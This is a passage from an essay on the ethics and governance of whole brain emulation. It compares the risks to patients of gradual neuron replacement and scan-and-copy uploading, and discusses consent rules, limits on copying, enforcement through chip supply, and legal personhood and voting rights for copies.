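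But someone still has to go first, and the routes differ in whom early errors harm. In scan-and-copy, they mostly harm flawed emulations, though the volunteer also loses her brain. In gradual replacement, they harm a living patient, and doctors can't put back the neurons they have removed. The patient's risk also accumulates with each operation. If each of the 100 monthly operations in Chalmers's example carried a 1% chance of serious harm, the patient would have only a 37% chance of completing the procedure unharmed. To keep the total risk below 5%, the risk per operation would have to be about one-twentieth as high.

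She could also become dependent on the manufacturer. A patient with a third of her brain replaced would need repairs, power supplies and security updates for the rest of her life. If the firm went bankrupt or raised its prices, she could not easily switch to another product. Her right to refuse further operations would do little to protect her from problems with the devices she already had.

The route wouldn't eliminate emulated test subjects either. Engineers would want to know how thousands of devices behave together before putting them into a patient, and the obvious way to find out is to simulate them. If they simulated enough of a brain for long enough, they might create someone like Emma. Regulators could insist on smaller simulations, but the first patients would then bear more of the risk.

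Carboncopies (2025) expects emulation to "inevitably intersect with medicine and patient care", and is developing an ethics framework that covers informed consent and fair access. Medical rules already give patients considerable protection and could apply to gradual replacement from the first operation, whereas emulations would need new rules. Gradual replacement therefore probably causes fewer wrongs in total, but patients would bear a larger share of the remaining harm.

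### Rules that keep choices open

Consent rules could help with every route. A volunteer could give separate permission for the scan, for running the emulation, for each type of work and for the number of copies. Laboratories could wait to run a human scan until emulated animals had passed tests of long-term learning. Copies could also have the right to withdraw from work the original had accepted for them. Without that right, consent to a scan would give the owner nearly everything OpenMind had.

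Consent also requires better information than anyone can give today. A project that Carboncopies helps to run offers $100,000 to the first team that can read a significant memory, or another learned function, from a map of neural connections alone. In November 2025 it gave four papers $25,000 each for progress towards that goal. Until someone wins the main prize, a volunteer can't be confident that a map of her neural connections would preserve what she has learned.

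Limits on copying would reduce the commercial advantage of scan-and-copy without banning it. In the earlier break-even example, a firm spent $1 billion on one upload and earned $49,500 a year from each copy. If the law allowed only 1,000 copies, it would need

$1,000,000,000 / (1,000 × $49,500) ≈ 20 years

to recover its money, about as long as an employer who paid for one gradual procedure and earned the same amount from the patient's work. The firm would then have little reason to prefer scan-and-copy.

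Limits on copying are easiest to enforce at the beginning, while each emulation needs 20,000 AI chips and the world's supply can run only about 2,000 emulations. Inspectors could then look for them in large data centres. If each emulation needed only 20 chips, the same supply could run two million, and Hanson's objection about hidden copies would be much stronger. The limits may therefore give slower routes time to catch up, but they are unlikely to hold permanently.

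Legal personhood would do more for an individual upload. She could own her files, keep her wages and ask a court to stop someone from deleting her. Personhood would also protect people who upload gradually, who could otherwise lose their rights when they moved from hardware in the skull to an outside computer. A developer might evade the law by making partial emulations and claiming they weren't people, so the law would need to protect doubtful cases too. Bradley and Saad suggest taxing systems according to how many signs of moral status they show and how badly their users treat them. Such a tax would discourage the worst treatment even where a court couldn't decide whether the system was a person.

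Personhood raises a separate problem because most rights belong to individuals and an emulation can be copied. If every copy could vote, a group of copies with enough computers could win an election by making more copies. A legislature could protect each copy from deletion and cruelty while dividing one vote among all the copies of a person, but copies that had lived apart for decades could reasonably object to sharing a vote.

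Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* holds that people must decide who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing before the technology matures. Bradley and Saad argue for starting early because useful emulations are not imminent, so nobody yet has a financial reason to ignore their interests. In the advocacy rule, C is probably highest now, before any firm owns an emulation that it would lose under the law. The rules could be useful whichever route works first, even if AI arrives before it, as long as human governments can still enforce them.
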